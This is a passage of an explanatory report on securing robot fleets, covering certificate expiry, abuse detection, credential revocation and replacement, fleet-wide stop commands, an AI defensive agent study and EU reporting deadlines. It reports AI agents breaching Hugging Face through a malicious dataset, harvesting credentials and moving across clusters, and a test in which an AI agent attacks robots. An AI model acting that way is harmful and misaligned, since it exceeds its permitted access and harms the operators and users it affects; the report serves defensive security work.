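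A shared expiry date can do the same damage years after it was set. Awabot, a telepresence robot company, reports that a critical security certificate expired on 30 September 2021. Robots that did not connect to its servers between 15 and 30 September can no longer authenticate automatically. They pause indefinitely at a "Checking configuration" screen until somebody installs new software by hand. On one model, this means replacing or rewriting a memory card. On another, it means making a rescue drive and overwriting the internal storage. Awabot does not say how many robots were affected.

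A larger failure began around 9 March 2025, when Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio streaming devices stopped working. Users and independent researchers traced the fault to an expired intermediate certificate, which links a device's certificate to the top-level certificate authority, according to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch*. Google (2025) did not name the cause in its support posts. It began sending out a fix on 13 March, which only connected devices could receive. Owners who had factory-reset their devices while trying to repair them also needed a new version of the phone app, which reached all users on 20 March.

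Expiry depends on a correct clock. An intruder who can turn back a robot's clock can make old permissions valid again. One user on the support forum suggested a similar trick, setting the date back to 1 March to get the update, though it may not have worked.

Makers can avoid such failures by renewing certificates early and checking that the renewal worked. AWS describes an automated daily process that lists certificates with less than 30 days left. If a device crashes while receiving its new certificate, it appears in the next day's list and the process starts again. The old certificate stays valid until the new one is in place. Renewal is harder for devices that stay offline. Ardexa, whose cloud service manages remote devices, had to give every device a new certificate by 30 June 2026. According to its *Certificate upgrades*, it could update online devices automatically, but somebody had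 to reconnect those that stayed offline.

Spreading expiry dates over a year also helps. If renewal broke, a fleet of 1,000 would lose about three robots a day instead of all of them at once. A certificate that all the robots share would still expire for the whole fleet on the same day, so the robots need to trust its replacement well before then.

### Noticing one identity that addresses many robots

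An ordinary owner's account contacts one or two robots, so the control service can suspend any owner's account that contacts ten. At the rate in the Romo case, Azdoufal would have passed that limit in less than a second. The count has to include robots whose messages the broker delivers to the account, because a single wildcard subscription can receive messages from many robots without sending any commands.

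A dispatcher contacts every robot as part of its job, so the operator has to look for changes in its behaviour instead of counting the robots it contacts. A dispatcher that normally sends only transport orders should trigger an alarm if it starts changing settings. A thief with many accounts can also stay under the limit on each one. A hundred free accounts that contact nine robots each could reach 900 robots, so the service should look for accounts that share an internet address or were created together.

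False alarms limit how drastic the automatic response can be. With a million accounts and one false alarm a day for every 100,000, the operator gets ten false alarms a day. If there is one real theft a month, there are about 300 false alarms for each theft. The service could automatically block an account from contacting more robots and require a fresh sign-in, which takes an innocent owner a minute, but a person should usually decide whether to stop the fleet.

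### How quickly a cancellation takes effect

According to AWS's *UpdateCertificate*, when a certificate is deactivated, AWS disconnects every device using it within a few minutes and refuses to let it reconnect. If this takes three minutes, a thief working at the Romo rate could see another 2,200 devices. The thief also has the time it takes to notice the theft and decide what to do. If an alarm takes one minute and an employee takes ten to respond, the thief has 14 minutes in all, mostly because of the employee's response time.

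A maker can also cancel a credential in one place and leave it working in another, so a list of cancelled tokens has to reach every server. AWS's *Revoked device certificate still active* describes a check for certificates that their issuer has revoked but AWS still accepts, perhaps through an error or oversight. DJI had a comparable problem with its software fix for the Romo, which DroneXL reports came in patches on 8 and 10 February. The first patch had not reached every server, so Azdoufal could still see thousands of vacuums after DJI had told The Verge that the problem was fixed.

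A robot that checks permissions itself must receive notice when one is cancelled. An offline robot cannot, so it will accept a stolen permission until the permission expires. A maker might therefore choose short lifetimes for permissions that robots check offline and rely more on cancellation for those that servers check.

### Replacing every key

Sometimes nobody can tell exactly which credentials a thief has copied. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, faced this problem after an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials for the company's cloud and server clusters, and moved through several clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

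Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It rebuilt the compromised machines and advised users to replace their access tokens. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It says this took hours instead of days. It also changed its alerts so a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

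A robot maker would have to do the same work on its servers and then deal with the robots. It should replace the central credentials first, because a thief who still has an administrator account or a signing key can obtain the robots' new credentials. AWS recommends issuing a new certificate, checking that the device can connect with it and only then revoking the old one, which keeps healthy robots working. If an intruder controls a robot, this order would give the intruder the new credential, so the maker should cut off that robot and clean it before issuing one.

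The robots also need a way to tell whether a replacement key is genuine. If they accept any new key signed with the stolen one, the thief can make them trust the thief's own key. The maker can prevent this by signing replacements with a separate recovery key that it keeps offline. Unlike Hugging Face's servers, robots in storage may still miss the change and need repair by hand, as Awabot's robots did.

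### A stop command for the whole fleet

The maker may want to stop every robot while it replaces keys. The stop command is also shared authority, so a thief who obtains it can halt the fleet too.

Stopping a moving robot can also be dangerous. A humanoid that loses motor power may fall on somebody, and a forklift that brakes hard may drop its load. The operator should therefore command each robot to reach a safe state, and the robot should use its own sensors to determine how. A car might pull over, while a forklift might lower its load before stopping. The operator can stop the fleet in groups to keep routes clear, but stopping 20 groups at 30-second intervals takes nearly ten minutes, and an intruder can do more harm in that time.

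Operators can also stop a fleet by refusing to renew the robots' permissions. This works even if the thief blocks the stop command, because the permissions expire on their own, but with 60-minute permissions some robots could keep running for up to an hour. Anyone who can disable the renewal service can also stop the fleet, so the robots' behaviour at expiry needs as much testing as the stop command. If an intruder controls a robot's main computer, the robot may keep running despite a stop command or an expired permission, and then only a separate circuit or a person beside it can stop it.

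### An AI agent as the defender

Automated defence could shorten the wait for a human response. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes controlled tests in which an AI agent attacked two robots with known flaws, Unitree's G1 humanoid and the Hookii mower. Each robot faced the agent first without protection and then with the Robot Immune System, which combines a firewall, hardened settings, logging and a defensive AI agent.

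The attacking agent achieved 14% of its goals on the G1 humanoid, down from 79%, and 8% on the mower, down from 75%. It did not gain full privileges or control of safety functions in any protected run. The defender reportedly flagged the intrusion within 8 seconds on the humanoid and 12 seconds on the mower. The humanoid kept working, while the mower stopped safely. The paper calls the timings illustrative, so they are weak evidence of how fast the system would react elsewhere.

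Mayoral-Vilches's company sells the Robot Immune System, so he has a direct interest in the result. The comparison also doesn't show how much the AI agent contributed, because the protected robots had the firewall and hardened settings too. Closing the mower's debugging interface would block a known way in without any AI. A useful test would compare the full system with and without the agent, and someone outside the company should run it.

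The defensive agent may also create new shared authority. On the G1, its response included replacing encryption keys used across the whole fleet. An intruder who took over an agent with that power could lock every owner out of their robots. On the mower, the agent cut the connection to the message broker, which left the robot with the offline problem described above. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that a defensive agent can be attacked too and says people should supervise it.

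### Reporting deadlines in the European Union

The reporting duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its main requirements take effect. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Makers send these reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

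The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Researchers' demonstrations, such as those on the Yarbo and Romo robots, would not trigger it, but an attack like the one on GL.iNet's customers probably would. Twenty-four hours is very slow for robots already under attack, since an intruder may need only minutes. The reports are more useful to other makers whose products have the same flaw, if the authorities warn them in time.

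That time may be short. Mayoral-Vilches cites Zero Day Clock data showing that the median time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The data cover only exploited vulnerabilities, which make up less than 1% of the recent total, and the 2025 median is zero partly because times are rounded to whole days. Most of the drop came before AI agents could exploit vulnerabilities.

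He concludes that a single security assessment before sale is no longer enough and that the law should require continuous defence by AI agents, a service his company sells. The data support faster patching and repeated testing, but they don't show that an AI agent has to do either. The 72-hour notification deadline already gives makers a reason to log which robots each account contacts, because without those logs they will have little to put in the notification.
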